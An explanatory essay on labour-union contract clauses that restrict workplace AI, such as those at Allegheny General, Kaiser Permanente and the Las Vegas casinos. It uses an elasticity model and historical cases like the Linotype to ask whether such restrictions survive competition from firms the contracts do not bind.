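# Labor agreements that restrict AI, and whether they survive competition from firms they do not bind

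## What collective agreements are and how they restrict AI

A collective agreement is a contract between a labor union and one or more employers that sets pay, hours and working conditions for a whole group of workers. Unions have bargained over machinery for generations, and since about 2023 a growing number have bargained over artificial intelligence. American nurses, actors, screenwriters, dockworkers, hotel housekeepers and university librarians now work under agreements that contain restrictions, meaning clauses that forbid certain uses of AI or automation, delay them, attach conditions to them or make them more expensive.

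Each agreement binds only the employers that signed it. In Pittsburgh, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital ratified a contract on October 26, 2026 that includes the hospital's first agreement on AI (Goldstein, 2026, *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*). Nurses at Magee-Women's Hospital, which belongs to the competing UPMC system, were still bargaining for a first contract. Allegheny General is therefore a covered employer, or signatory, while Magee is an outsider, a firm that competes for the same customers without being party to the agreement. Coverage is the share of a market's output produced under the agreement. Whether a restriction can last while outsiders stay free of it depends partly on how much it costs the covered employer, which varies greatly from clause to clause.

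### Whom an agreement binds and what enforces it

American workers mostly choose unions workplace by workplace, so negotiations with one employer usually don't include others. Once a majority in a bargaining unit (a defined group of jobs, such as the registered nurses at one hospital) chooses a union, the union negotiates for everyone in the unit, including people who never join.

Some American employers bargain through a multiemployer association, which negotiates one contract for many firms. Hollywood's studios use the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), and employers at the Atlantic and Gulf ports use the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX). In much of continental Europe, employers usually bargain this way. A union and an employers' association set minimum terms for an industry, regionally or nationwide, and individual companies may add to them. Some governments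 then apply those terms to firms that never signed, which is called extension.

Broad bargaining can also give way to local bargaining. Kaiser Permanente, a health system with more than 240,000 employees, negotiated nationally for decades with a federation of its unions. In February 2026, during a bitter dispute over pay, it announced that it would deal only with each local union separately. The two sides had already settled the AI terms nationally, and Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), who followed the talks, report in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* that those terms went into every local contract as an addendum.

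Agreements run for a fixed term. The Allegheny General agreement lasts three years, Kaiser's lasts four, and the contracts Las Vegas casino workers won in 2023 last five. So a casino clause written in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, still applies to machines the casino buys in 2028.

A union's main source of leverage at renewal is the strike. Nurses at Allegheny General voted 99 percent in favor of authorizing one eleven days before they ratified their contract. Kaiser's unions walked out twice, once for five days and once for four weeks. While a contract is in force, the union has usually promised not to strike. It instead enforces the terms through grievance arbitration, in which a private judge makes a binding ruling on whether the employer broke the agreement. When the contract expires, American labor law generally requires the employer to keep most terms in place while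 talks continue, and the union is again free to strike.

Arbitration can reverse a layoff, but it is slow. Western Illinois University sent layoff notices to more than 100 people in 2024 to close a budget gap, and its faculty librarians lost their jobs in mid-May 2025, according to NPR Illinois' *Arbitrator* (2026). On May 31, 2026, an arbitrator found that the university had violated its agreement. The university had to offer five librarians and two other professionals their jobs back with back pay, their parent union, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), announced. The dispute did not involve AI, but a worker who loses a job to software in breach of an AI clause would go through the same procedure and could expect a similar wait.

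### How many workers have a union contract

Few workers in the United States are covered by collective agreements. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026), 10.0 percent of wage and salary workers belonged to a union in 2025, down from 20.1 percent in 1983. Unions represented a slightly larger share, 11.2 percent, because 1.8 million people worked under a union contract without reporting membership.

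| Group, 2025 | Union members (%) | Represented by a union (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All wage and salary workers | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Public sector | 32.9 | 36.4 |
| Private sector | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Private education | 13.4 | 15.7 |
| Transportation and warehousing (includes ports and trucking) | 13.6 | 14.9 |
| Motion pictures and sound recording | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| Hotels and other accommodation | 7.6 | 8.3 |
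| Health care and social assistance | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Broadcasting and content providers | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Management, administrative and waste services (includes call center contractors) | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Publishing | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Professional and technical services (includes advertising agencies) | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The industry rows cover only private employers. They rest on small samples, and the survey missed October because of the federal government shutdown. They also count workers across the whole country, while firms compete in particular markets, where coverage can be very different. For example, about one accommodation worker in twelve has union representation nationally, but every casino resort on the Las Vegas Strip is now unionized, according to the Culinary Union (2025), which represents casino and hotel workers there. A Strip hotel that accepts a costly clause therefore competes with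 neighboring resorts that also have union contracts.

### Six kinds of restriction

**Bans.** A ban forbids a named use of technology. The clearest American case is the dockworkers' contract on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, which rules out fully automated terminals. Bans are harder to find in hospitals, universities and hotels, where they tend to appear as union demands rather than agreed terms. *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (Canadian HR Reporter, 2026) reports, for instance, that the Canadian Union of Public Employees wants to bar employers from using emotional or facial recognition tools on staff. An employer may still use anything the clause does not name, so a ban's reach depends heavily on how it defines the forbidden use. A ban costs the employer whatever the forbidden machine would have saved, which is nothing while the machine works badly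 but grows every year the machine improves.

**Human staffing minimums.** These clauses set a minimum number of human staff without restricting the technology itself. The City University of New York's contract requires that the instructor of record for every course, online or in person, hold an instructional staff title; the AFT lists this rule in a toolkit of contract language that it updated in May 2026. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it prevents CUNY from running a course with no instructor, while still allowing instructors to use software that drafts lectures and grades essays. On its own, the rule would also allow one instructor to take on far more students with AI's help, which a required student-to-instructor ratio would prevent.

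Nurses bargain over staffing ratios, and Allegheny General's AI agreement aims to protect both those ratios and nurses' clinical judgment. It covers about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners until October 2029. Presumably the hospital can still buy software that writes notes or flags a deteriorating patient, as long as it does not use the software to justify putting fewer nurses on a ward. Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) placed the deal among several recent ones that reflect health workers' worries about AI in medical decisions. AJMC (2026) reported that a New York strike, which Fortune (2026) called the city's largest by nurses in decades, ended with AI safeguards in the contracts of three hospital systems. Like a ban, a ratio costs a hospital almost nothing as long as it would have hired those nurses anyway, but the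 cost rises once a competitor outside the agreement can run a safe ward with fewer.

Some agreements require consent and pay for copying a person's voice, face or manner of performing. Actors' contracts contain the most elaborate versions, but similar terms also appear in university contracts. Under a 2025 to 2029 contract covering librarians, archivists and curators, the University of Michigan needs an employee's written consent before it uses AI to reproduce that employee's voice or likeness. The university can still use a synthetic voice that copies nobody. An employer therefore pays extra only if it wants a particular person, and a generic narrator costs it the same as it costs a firm without such an agreement. The protection may be very valuable to a famous actor, but it probably does little to save the job of a librarian who records tutorials.

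**Notice-and-bargain clauses** require the employer to tell the union before it introduces a technology and to negotiate over it. This is a large group, and many of the university versions require much less than bargaining. Brown University must notify its postdoctoral researchers' union of AI policies that affect working conditions, and discuss them. Oregon State University has a joint committee, with equal numbers from each side, that has to meet only once a year. AAUP's *Examples of Memoranda of Understanding* (2026) summarizes another memorandum, under which the parties may discuss AI only where it replaces or automates employees' professional judgment, expertise or discretion. Heartland Community College's faculty have a more useful right, which is to see vendor contracts and data collection protocols on request.

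Kaiser's agreement is the most ambitious of the consultative type. It covers about 62,000 workers and sets up a national task force of five union and five management members, which receives information about planned AI systems and makes recommendations but has no veto. It also lets more than 3,500 existing teams of frontline staff propose uses of AI. The hardest argument in more than 150 hours of talks was about timing. Labor wanted a voice from the moment managers define the problem a tool is supposed to solve, while management doubted that this was feasible, given confidentiality and how scattered Kaiser's technology decisions are. Kochan and colleagues call the agreement a landmark, but Kochan had presented the framework for worker involvement to both sides before bargaining began.

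Nurses at the University of California have a contract that gives them a central role in "selecting, designing, and validating new technology", according to the Daily Bruin (2025). In May 2026 UPTE, the union for the university's technology workers, added 2,100 people to a unit that now numbers 8,400. NABET-CWA's *IT Workers Join UPTE-CWA, Form Largest Tech Union in the Country* lists programmers, database administrators and instructional designers among the job titles. The new members are covered by a contract ratified in November 2025, after four strikes and a year and a half of talks (Santa Barbara Independent, 2025). The contract lets the union bargain over the deployment of AI, according to *We Just Formed the Largest Tech Union in America* by Belasco (2026), a UPTE officer. How much this protects workers will depend on the first serious dispute. Under American law, an employer with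 a duty to bargain must negotiate in good faith but does not have to agree to anything.

Notice-and-bargain clauses delay an employer's use of AI. The employer loses the savings it would have made during the notice period, and its managers spend time in meetings. A competitor not bound by the agreement gets a head start of a few months. After that the gap closes, unless the union has won other concessions in bargaining.

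**Cost-parity clauses.** A cost-parity clause makes using AI cost about as much as hiring the person it replaces, without limiting how much the employer uses it. Performers' unions have pursued the idea because consent rules don't cover synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that copy no real person. If an actor costs $1,000 a day and the software costs $50, the clause would require the producer to pay a further $950, perhaps into the union's health or pension fund. A producer bound by the agreement then saves no money by using the software, but may still want it for speed or for shots that no actor could perform. A producer outside the agreement pays only $50. This cost gap is easier to see than under the other five kinds of clause because the agreement itself specifies the extra payment.

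**Protection against layoff.** The last kind of provision lets the employer install whatever AI it wants but restricts what happens to the staff. Under a 2026 memorandum at Eastern Illinois University, the university will not lay off anyone in a union-represented position "as a direct result of utilizing new or existing GenAI tools and technologies", and it should not reduce anyone's appointment level for that reason.

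The phrase "direct result" limits what the clause covers. In October 2025, before the memorandum, the same university eliminated 17 staff positions, declined to bring back 23 instructors on annual contracts and four academic support professionals, and left 19 vacancies unfilled. Its president blamed falling revenue, including the loss of more than $1 million in federal funding, according to The Daily Eastern News (2025). The new clause would not have prevented cuts made for that reason. Nor does it stop a university from leaving posts empty when people retire and using software to do their work. A union that suspected AI was the real cause of cuts would normally have to prove it to an arbitrator, which could be hard because budget problems and new software often arrive together.

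General job security avoids this problem of proof because it applies regardless of why a job disappeared. According to UPTE's *Join the TECH UNION at UC*, the University of California's technology workers have a right to an open position before any layoff, layoffs in order of seniority, and up to three years of rehire rights. The university also cannot replace them with contractors. Such terms arguably protect workers against AI better than a clause that names AI, and they cost the employer more.

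The Las Vegas hotel contracts compensate workers who lose their jobs to technology. The Culinary union first won advance notice of job-affecting technology in 2018. In 2023 it improved the terms in agreements with Caesars, MGM and Wynn, which cover about 35,000 workers according to Bloomberg Government's *Wynn Staff Seals Union Pact, Strengthening Hold on Vegas Casinos* (2023). Ted Pappageorge, the union's secretary-treasurer, described the terms in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *MGM workers cast 99 percent of votes for Culinary union contract*. He said employers must give six months' notice, involve the union in choosing prototypes and vendors, and offer training to anyone the technology affects, and that workers who still lose their jobs receive $2,000 per year of service and six more months of health and pension benefits.

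Under that severance provision, a housekeeper with ten years' service would receive $20,000. This equals about 21 weeks of wages at $962 a week, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' national median for full-time union members in accommodation. A machine that replaced the housekeeper would save that much in wages in under five months, leaving aside benefits and the price of the machine, and the casino would keep all later savings. Because the payment is small relative to those savings, an employer facing outside competition could bear it fairly easily compared with a ban, but it also does less to preserve the job.

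AI creates a further difficulty because a tool may be harmless when it arrives and take over a job two years later. Pappageorge says in *As VP meets with Las Vegas hospitality workers* that the clause applies whenever the effect appears. The union seems to use its rights. Pappageorge said in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas hospitality braces for AI, but automation leads the way* that it has invoked the technology provisions "multiple times every month" since 2023. This is the union's own count of how often it raised the clauses, and it does not show how many jobs they saved.

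### How common the clauses are

Nobody knows what share of American union contracts restrict AI. The largest collection of provisions, *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge 2025), compiled at the University of California's Berkeley Labor Center, draws on more than 175 agreements out of over 500 reviewed. That proportion, about a third, can't be applied to all American union contracts, because the collection is a reference tool for people who want to see what others have negotiated, not a random sample. It includes long-standing provisions on workplace technology as well as recent ones on AI. It also counts agreements rather than workers, so a contract for 60 librarians counts as much as one for 60,000 nurses.

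Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist at Columbia University, surveyed 1,634 union members in early 2025 for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). Of these, 38 percent reported at least one clause on electronic monitoring or automated management, most often a requirement that the employer give notice, and 42 percent did not know. If everyone who gave a definite answer was right, the true share could be anywhere from 38 to 80 percent, too wide a range to be a useful estimate. The questions were also about tools that track workers and use the data to manage them, so a member whose contract forbids replacing people with AI but does not mention tracking would have been correct to answer no.

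### Employers that refuse

Many employers will not sign such clauses. In August 2025, Harvard University rejected a union's proposed AI article in its own proposed *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which asserted the university's right to use AI "in its sole discretion" and offered discussion forums instead.

Crystal Braunwarth, who co-chairs the AI committee of the British Columbia Federation of Labour, told Phan Nay (2026), in *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?*, that Canadian employers of longshore workers, health care staff and teachers have all refused AI proposals on the grounds that nobody yet knows what AI is and that it is moving too fast. In the bargaining round that began in October 2025, for example, the faculty and staff union at the British Columbia Institute of Technology asked the institute to add AI to the contract's existing article on technological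 change, create a joint committee, disclose AI surveillance, and have a human review any hiring or disciplinary decision made by AI. Chris Hudson, the institute's vice-president for people, culture and inclusion, replied that the pace of change made it impractical to agree on wording, and that the institute already had an AI council made up of its own leaders. The union judged that it would not make progress, dropped the proposals and settled in May 2026.

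The argument that AI changes too quickly has some force against a ban or a detailed definition, which can become outdated within a contract's term. It has much less force against a committee, since regular meetings are an obvious way to deal with a changing technology. A film technicians' union in the same province, IATSE Local 891, also provides a counterexample. Its contract defines machine learning and generative AI, requires employers to consult before deploying a tool, and shields workers from liability if a tool they were told to use breaks copyright law. Some of the wording dates from 2023. Braunwarth, who also works for the local, says that it "holds up" but needs a revamp.

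Ontario's hospitals won for nearly the opposite reason. A three-member board settled their contract by interest arbitration, in which arbitrators write the terms of a new agreement instead of interpreting an old one. The case covered 14,000 employees at 57 hospitals that bargain together. Their union, OPSEU, asked that hospitals give notice whenever they anticipated using AI. According to Canadian HR Reporter, the board rejected the request in August 2026 because the existing article on technological change was already broad enough to cover AI. If that is right, the refusals in British Columbia may hurt some unions less than they appear to, because many older contracts contain similar articles. The union at the British Columbia Institute of Technology says it intends to use the tools it already has.

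These reasons have little to do with competition. Most of the employers are public bodies, which lose little business to a competitor with better software. Kaiser, however, competes with other health insurers, and its managers told the unions during their talks that they had to adopt AI quickly to remain competitive.

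## Why outside competition might undo a restriction

Kaiser's managers were making a very old argument. If a covered employer gives up a cheaper way of working while its competitors keep it, customers will move to the competitors until the employer either abandons the restriction or has few jobs left for it to protect. This erosion argument predicts that restrictions won't last, so testing it requires defining "last."

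### Four measures of durability

Durability is how well a restriction lasts, measured by whether its text survives renewal, covered employers obey it, coverage holds, and the protected workers keep their work and pay.

A restriction can do well on some of these and badly on others. Suppose a country's publishers release 1,000 audiobooks a year, and a narrators' union has an agreement with the publishers of 800 of them that bans synthetic voices. Five years later the two sides have renewed the ban word for word and the union has not had to file a grievance, so the ban looks like a success from the contract and the arbitration record alone. But publishers outside the agreement now release 1,500 audiobooks a year, nearly all read by software, and the covered publishers release only 500. Coverage has fallen from 80 percent to 25 percent, and the union's narrators have lost more than a third of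 their work.

Coverage can also fall sharply without hurting anyone, at least for a while. If the covered publishers had kept releasing 800 titles while outside publishers went from 200 to 3,200, coverage would have fallen to 20 percent, but no narrator would have lost a job.

### The erosion argument, step by step

The argument has five steps:

1. AI makes a product cheaper or better.
2. Outsiders are free to use it.
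3. Customers switch to whoever offers the lower price or the better product.
4. Covered employers lose sales, or move work to places the agreement does not reach.
5. The union gives up the restriction, or its members lose their jobs.

A tool that can do a task does not necessarily save money. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) gives relative cost, product demand, liability, regulation, worker acceptance and the expense of reorganizing a workplace as much importance as technical capability in determining adoption. Even mature machines spread gradually. The world's factories had 4.664 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, 9 percent more than a year earlier. At that rate the number doubles in about eight years, which is longer than most union contracts last. But these obstacles mostly affect the timing of outside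 competition, because the costs of lawsuits and reorganization stay roughly the same while the savings grow as the tools improve.

Outside firms may also be less free to use AI than this argument requires. A law can restrict all of them, and some nonunion employers match union terms to discourage their staff from organizing. A union can also organize an outside firm's staff, as at Magee-Women's Hospital. But organizing works only where the firm employs people in the protected occupation, and a start-up that makes audiobooks entirely with software has no narrators to organize.

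Customers often can't or won't switch to a competitor. An ambulance usually takes a patient to a suitable hospital nearby, and few students would leave a public university because another campus grades essays more cheaply. Some people prefer human work and will pay extra for it. Switching seems much more likely for something like product descriptions on a shopping site, where the buyer sees only the result and may not care who wrote it.

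A covered employer that earns large profits from a good location or a famous name can pay for the restriction out of those profits instead of raising prices and losing customers, though it may invest less in future. Some employers also cannot move the work elsewhere. A hotel has to clean its rooms where they are, and some contracts, like that of the University of California's technology workers, rule out contractors. Employers with thin profits and work that can be delivered over the internet are more exposed to outside competition.

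The last step leaves out some of the union's options. It can organize the outsiders, persuade lawmakers to bind them, or give up the restriction in exchange for money. The step also makes it easy to compare the jobs under a restriction with the jobs before it, when the right comparison is with the jobs that would exist without it. The union's narrators lost 300 titles a year under the ban. Without it, the covered publishers might have kept all their sales but given 400 of their 800 titles to software. In that case, the ban saved the narrators 100 titles a year, even though coverage collapsed.

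Unrestricted adoption can cost jobs. *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026) cites an estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that, in local U.S. labor markets, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. So a union could accept every earlier step of the erosion argument and still reasonably want the restriction, because it would prefer a slower loss to a faster one.

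### Where the argument comes from

Sidney and Beatrice Webb, who studied British trade unions in the 1890s, were optimistic about the effects of a "common rule", a minimum standard of pay, hours or safety that a union imposes on every employer in a trade. They argued that because no employer can undercut the others by paying less, employers have to compete through better management, workers and machinery. Weak firms close, efficient ones take over their business, and the number of jobs need not fall.

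The Webbs' optimism is hard to apply to AI. A common rule on wages pushes employers toward better machines, but a ban on machines prevents that response. Severance pay fits their account better because the employer can still modernize. The Webbs also did not think a rule was safe just because it covered a whole national trade. They noted that officials of the Lancashire cotton unions had to consider competition from Massachusetts and Bombay before pushing for a new factory law.

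*American Shoemakers, 1648–1895* (1909), by the American labor economist John R. Commons, describes what happens when a rule does not cover everyone. The study, reprinted in his *Labor and Administration* (1913), follows the trade from colonial Boston to the factory. Before 1792, journeymen in Philadelphia earned $1.40 for a pair of common boots. Over about fifteen years they raised this to $2.75. By 1835 the rate for wholesale work had dropped to $1.125, although shoemakers were still using much the same tools. But the market had changed. Canals, roads and bank credit allowed wholesale merchants to buy shoes from distant towns, sweatshops and prisons.

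During one general strike, Philadelphia's dealers and manufacturers of ladies' shoes voted to support the strikers and to keep to a uniform list of prices, reasoning that the public would hardly notice a small increase. Nine months later they had formed an association to fight the union. They could not control the wholesale merchants, who could buy elsewhere.

Commons thought that a cheap producer could hurt a whole trade without supplying much of the market. Such a producer was "a menace rather than an actual competitor", because a merchant could get everyone else to accept less by threatening to buy from it. An employer bargaining over AI can likewise point to a software company that has taken only 2 percent of the market. In Commons's account, shoemakers repeatedly tried to remove the threat, either through an organization that covered the competitors or through legislation. Labor economists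 later condensed this into the advice that a union must take wages out of competition. The better Philadelphia shoemakers also partly escaped the threat by moving into high-quality custom work, where pay held up.

Economists have a more general treatment of the same problem in the rules on the demand for labor that Alfred Marshall set out in 1890 and John Hicks refined in 1932. Employers want labor only because customers want what it produces. A rise in the cost of a group of workers therefore destroys many jobs under these conditions:

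- customers easily give up the product when its price rises;
- employers can easily replace the workers with something else;
- the supply of that replacement can grow without becoming much more expensive;
- the workers' pay makes up a large share of total costs.

Hicks added that a small share of costs protects workers only if customers can switch more easily than employers can replace labor.

AI threatens workers most directly by replacing them, because a company can run more copies of a program without driving up its price much. A ban prevents this inside covered firms, but customers can still buy from firms it doesn't cover. People may care a lot about audiobooks but little about which publisher makes them, so demand for covered publishers' audiobooks can be far more sensitive to price than demand for audiobooks as a whole. The size of that difference depends on how much of the market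 the ban covers.

### How coverage changes the loss

Elasticity measures sensitivity to price as the percentage change in a quantity when the price changes by 1 percent. Kaplow and Shapiro (2007), in *Antitrust*, derive the elasticity of demand for one large firm that shares its market with many small competitors. The same algebra applies to all covered employers as a group if they face the same cost increase and raise their prices together.

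Let *k* be coverage, *D* the elasticity of demand in the whole market, and *S* the elasticity of the outsiders' supply. Covered firms sell whatever customers buy in total, minus what outsiders sell. When the price rises by 1 percent, customers buy *D* percent less in total, and outsiders produce *S* percent more because each unit now earns them more. Covered firms lose sales on both counts. If total sales are 1, their loss is *D* + (1 − *k*)*S* percent of that total. Their own sales are only *k*, so the loss as a percentage of their own sales is

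*E* = (*D* + (1 − *k*)*S*) / *k*

Suppose that *D* is 1 and *S* is 2, and that a restriction adds 10 percent to covered employers' labor costs. If labor accounts for half of all their costs and they pass the full increase on to customers, their prices rise by 5 percent. At 90 percent coverage, *E* is about 1.3 and covered firms lose about 7 percent of their sales. They lose 20 percent at 50 percent coverage and 65 percent at 20 percent coverage. If these firms cannot replace workers with software, jobs will fall roughly in line with sales.

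A restriction can reduce covered firms' sales even if it doesn't raise their costs. Suppose AI lets outside firms produce 50 percent more at the same price. Because the price hasn't changed, customers buy no more in total, so each extra unit the outsiders sell replaces one from a covered firm. The fraction of sales that covered firms lose is half of (1 − *k*)/*k*, where *k* is their original share of the market. They lose about 6 percent if they started with 90 percent of the market, and 50 percent if they started with half.

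| Coverage | *E* | Sales lost after a 5% price rise | Sales lost when outsiders' output grows by half, price unchanged | Price cut that would keep all sales after that growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 | 7% | 6% | 4% |
| 50% | 4 | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 13 | 65% | 100% | 12% |

When coverage is below a third, the outsiders' extra output exceeds everything the covered firms sell, so the price must fall. The last column shows how far the covered firms would have to cut their price to keep their sales. Their own costs have not fallen, so the cut must come out of profits or wages. A union that accepts lower wages to keep both the ban and the jobs has still lost on one of the measures of durability.

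As covered firms lose market share, further price rises also take away a larger fraction of their sales. At 50 percent coverage, the first 5 percent price rise reduces the covered firms' market share to about 42 percent. With a second rise of the same size, they would lose about a quarter of their remaining sales.

The value of 2 for the outsiders' supply elasticity is only illustrative, and it may be much too low for digital products. A factory needs years to double its output, while a company that sells synthetic narration can rent more computers the same day. If *S* were 50, covered firms that raised prices by 5 percent would lose a third of their sales, even at 90 percent coverage. In the extreme case that Kaplow and Shapiro mention, competitors will supply any amount at some fixed price, so covered firms cannot charge more than that price, whatever their coverage.

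The formula assumes that goods are identical and all sell at one price. Both assumptions fail when buyers prefer human work. Suppose again that coverage is 50 percent and outsiders' output grows by half. If buyers who account for 30 percent of the market accept only human narrators and already buy from covered publishers, outsiders can take at most 20 of the covered firms' 50 percentage points of market share. Covered firms would then lose at most 40 percent of their sales instead of 50 percent.

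For goods that differ, Kaplow and Shapiro use the diversion ratio. When a firm raises its price and loses sales, the ratio measures the share of those sales that goes to a particular competitor. A low ratio between human and synthetic audiobooks would let covered publishers charge more without sending many customers to publishers outside the agreement. A preference for human narration helps only if buyers can tell it from synthetic narration, and shoemakers dealt with that problem by putting a union label on their shoes. If listeners come to prefer synthetic audiobooks because they can choose the narrator's accent and speed, covered publishers will lose sales even when they charge the same.

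### A sector with no outsiders

All the casino resorts on the Las Vegas Strip are unionized, so none has a neighbor that labor agreements do not bind. With full coverage, the formula reduces to the market's own elasticity, *D*. If *D* is 1, a 5 percent price increase reduces sales by only 5 percent.

But an outside firm can compete by selling a different product. A gambler who would have flown to Las Vegas can use an online casino on a phone instead, and online casinos don't need housekeepers. Agreements that cover every hotel room on the Strip therefore cover a much smaller share of gambling. Besides competition between handwork and machines, the Webbs described this kind of rivalry, such as iron replacing wood in bedsteads and railways competing with roads.

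The formula can account for the online casino either by widening the market to all gambling, which lowers *k*, or by keeping the market narrow and treating the casino as a new alternative for customers, which raises *D*. Doing both would count the same competitor twice. If *D* rises from 1 to 3, the 5 percent price rise reduces the fully covered resorts' sales by 15 percent. Under either method, a union that has signed up every firm in its industry is still exposed to competition from products that nobody considered part of the industry when it signed the contract. A new product may also draw customers away even before the resorts raise their prices.

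### When unions oppose new technology

Competition affects whether a union wants to restrict machines. Dowrick and Spencer (1994), in *Union Attitudes to Labor-Saving Innovation*, model the decision in three stages. The union first decides whether it favors a labor-saving innovation. It then bargains over wages, unless they are already fixed. Finally, the firms choose how much to produce and how many people to hire.

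Suppose an innovation lets each worker produce 10 percent more. The firm needs fewer workers for the same output, so jobs survive only if lower costs bring in enough new sales. A single firm can take those sales from its competitors, but an industry that adopts the innovation all at once has to find new customers, which is harder. Dowrick and Spencer cite a review in which six of eight estimates put the elasticity of industry-wide labor demand below 0.5. They conclude that unions are most likely to oppose an innovation when they organize a whole industry or craft, are sheltered from competition, and care more about jobs than wages. A union at one firm in a competitive industry is more likely to welcome the innovation. In the version of their model with the simplest demand curve, that union gains most when none of the other firms has a union.

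If that is right, we would expect unions to ask for strong restrictions mainly where few firms fall outside the agreement. This makes the erosion argument harder to test. A researcher might find that many restrictions survive and conclude that outside competition does not erode them, when the unions exposed to that competition never asked for a restriction.

Theories differ, however, on how outside competition affects union resistance. *Globalisation and union opposition to technological change*, by Lommerud, Meland and Straume, models two firms in different countries and finds that freer trade typically increases a union's opposition to labor-saving technology. Outside competition may therefore increase resistance in some markets and reduce it in others.

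Neither model addresses whether opposition succeeds. Dowrick and Spencer quote an earlier remark by the economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff that "unions that succeed in blocking technological change go out of business", and complain that it does not explain when unions behave differently. Unions usually do behave differently. In a 1984 survey of 775 British plants, 6 percent of union representatives strongly resisted technical change, 27 percent slightly resisted it, and the remaining two-thirds were in favor. *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation* (Parker 2022) contrasts dockworkers in Rotterdam, who have gone on strike to prevent or slow automation, with resort workers in Las Vegas, who had authorized a strike but settled for retraining and advance notice.

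### Do unionized employers adopt more slowly?

The erosion argument holds only if covered employers fall behind outsiders in using AI, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker voice and AI adoption* describes the influence of workers' representation on technology inside firms as "largely unstudied". The institute's project will combine German company records with new surveys of employers to see whether works councils affect which AI systems firms adopt and how they use them.

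German works councils represent employees in individual workplaces and are separate from unions. IAB-Forum's *Dual system of interest representation* explains that they are legally independent of the unions' industry-wide agreements. Evidence about works councils is therefore more relevant to consultation than to bans or cost-parity clauses.

Existing studies provide more evidence about who automation harms than about how fast it happens. *Organized Labor Versus Robots* (2025) links German workers' employment records to data on robots in individual plants. When a plant automates, a works council reduces the risk that existing workers will leave or lose their jobs there. This is good evidence that representation can protect workers after a plant automates, but it does not show that representation delays automation or causes the plant to lose business.

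That protection may reduce the hiring of newcomers. *Unions and Automation Risk* follows establishments over time and finds that automation can increase the hiring of junior and unskilled production workers, but that a union's presence cancels this effect. In a paper on how unions shape automation's effects on different generations, Huetsch argues that unions make it more expensive to change the size of a workforce, so firms hire fewer young people instead of laying off older ones, and some start shrinking before the new technology is in place. A restriction could therefore fully protect current workers while their occupation slowly disappears, and a count of layoffs will miss much of the damage.

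The evidence on coverage is better, although it concerns robots and union membership instead of AI clauses. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) estimated union membership by region and industry in 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018. The share of workers who belong to a union fell in regions more exposed to robots, because jobs moved out of traditionally unionized industries into less unionized ones. The study found no clear, systematic decline within the more exposed industries. This resembles the audiobook example, in which the union kept its members at covered publishers and the market grew elsewhere. But the European jobs moved between industries, not to direct competitors, so the study does not show that outsiders with robots took customers from firms whose unions had restricted robots.

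Coverage can also change as firms open and close. *The Demise of Works Councils in Germany* (2024) reports that the share of private workplaces with a works council fell substantially between 2007 and 2022, and that almost two-thirds of private-sector workers now have neither a council nor any similar right to a say. The entry and exit of firms seems to be one cause. In the public sector, where employers rarely go out of business, the share did not fall substantially. That contrast fits the erosion argument, but other differences between public and private employers could also explain it.

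## How earlier union restrictions on machines fared

Restrictions on older machines have run their full course, so it is possible to see how long they lasted and what ended them. In 1960 the labor economists Sumner Slichter, James Healy and E. Robert Livernash sorted unions' responses to new technology into five types. A study by the Government of Canada (1980) describes them roughly as follows:

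- acceptance, when the union does not oppose the technology;
- opposition, when it strikes over the technology or forbids members to use it;
- competition, when members try to keep the old method cheap enough to survive, for example by taking wage cuts;
- encouragement, when the union urges the employer to modernize in order to stay competitive;
- adjustment, when the union lets the technology in and bargains to control or cushion its effects.

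The Canadian study also reports a 1979 American survey by Doris McLaughlin that used these categories. About 49 percent of unions accepted new technology willingly, 25 percent opposed it, 24 percent sought adjustment and 3 percent encouraged it. None tried to compete. Opposition was usually only a first reaction, followed by acceptance or adjustment. But according to the study, adjustment can be a disguised form of opposition if the union's conditions cost more than the machine saves. A cost-parity clause is designed to have nearly this effect.

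Unions find it harder to keep opposing a machine when employers can run it somewhere without a union. Killingsworth (1962), in *Industrial Relations and Automation*, found that automation had spread furthest where employers could easily reassign duties, or where unions were weak or absent, as in data processing. It had made little progress on the railroads or in printing, entertainment and the maritime trades, where strict lines separated jobs. These industries used very different machines, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference the unions caused.

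Killingsworth's Ford examples are more telling because they involve one company and one union. Ford wanted to combine duties from seven skilled trades into one job looking after automated equipment. At one new plant, it created the job before the union organized the workers and kept it afterwards despite the union's efforts. At a long-established plant, the union refused the change and the trades stayed separate.

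### Printers and typesetting machines

In 1887 printers still set type by hand, one letter at a time. The Linotype, a keyboard machine that cast whole lines of type in metal, let one operator do the work of about four hand compositors. The International Typographical Union accepted the Linotype but restricted who could run it. In 1889 it required that trained printers run the machines and instructed local unions to set the pay. Until 1903 it also kept apprentices off the machines almost entirely, so that the openings went to displaced hand compositors.

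By January 1904 about 7,500 Linotypes were running in the United States and Canada. Barnett (1926), in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, estimated that they could have displaced 36,000 hand compositors. He multiplied the number of machines by four, added half because many ran more than one shift, and subtracted a fifth because operators worked eight hours a day instead of ten.

Actual losses were far smaller. At 15 New York printing offices, 293 machines reduced the number of printers from 1,512 to 968. The 36 percent cut was severe, but each machine replaced fewer than two printers on average. Cheaper typesetting then created more work. Publishers printed larger newspapers, and most of those with Linotypes stopped buying the ready-made plates they had used to avoid the cost of hand composition. After 1897, according to Barnett, growing demand more than made up for the jobs the machines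 eliminated.

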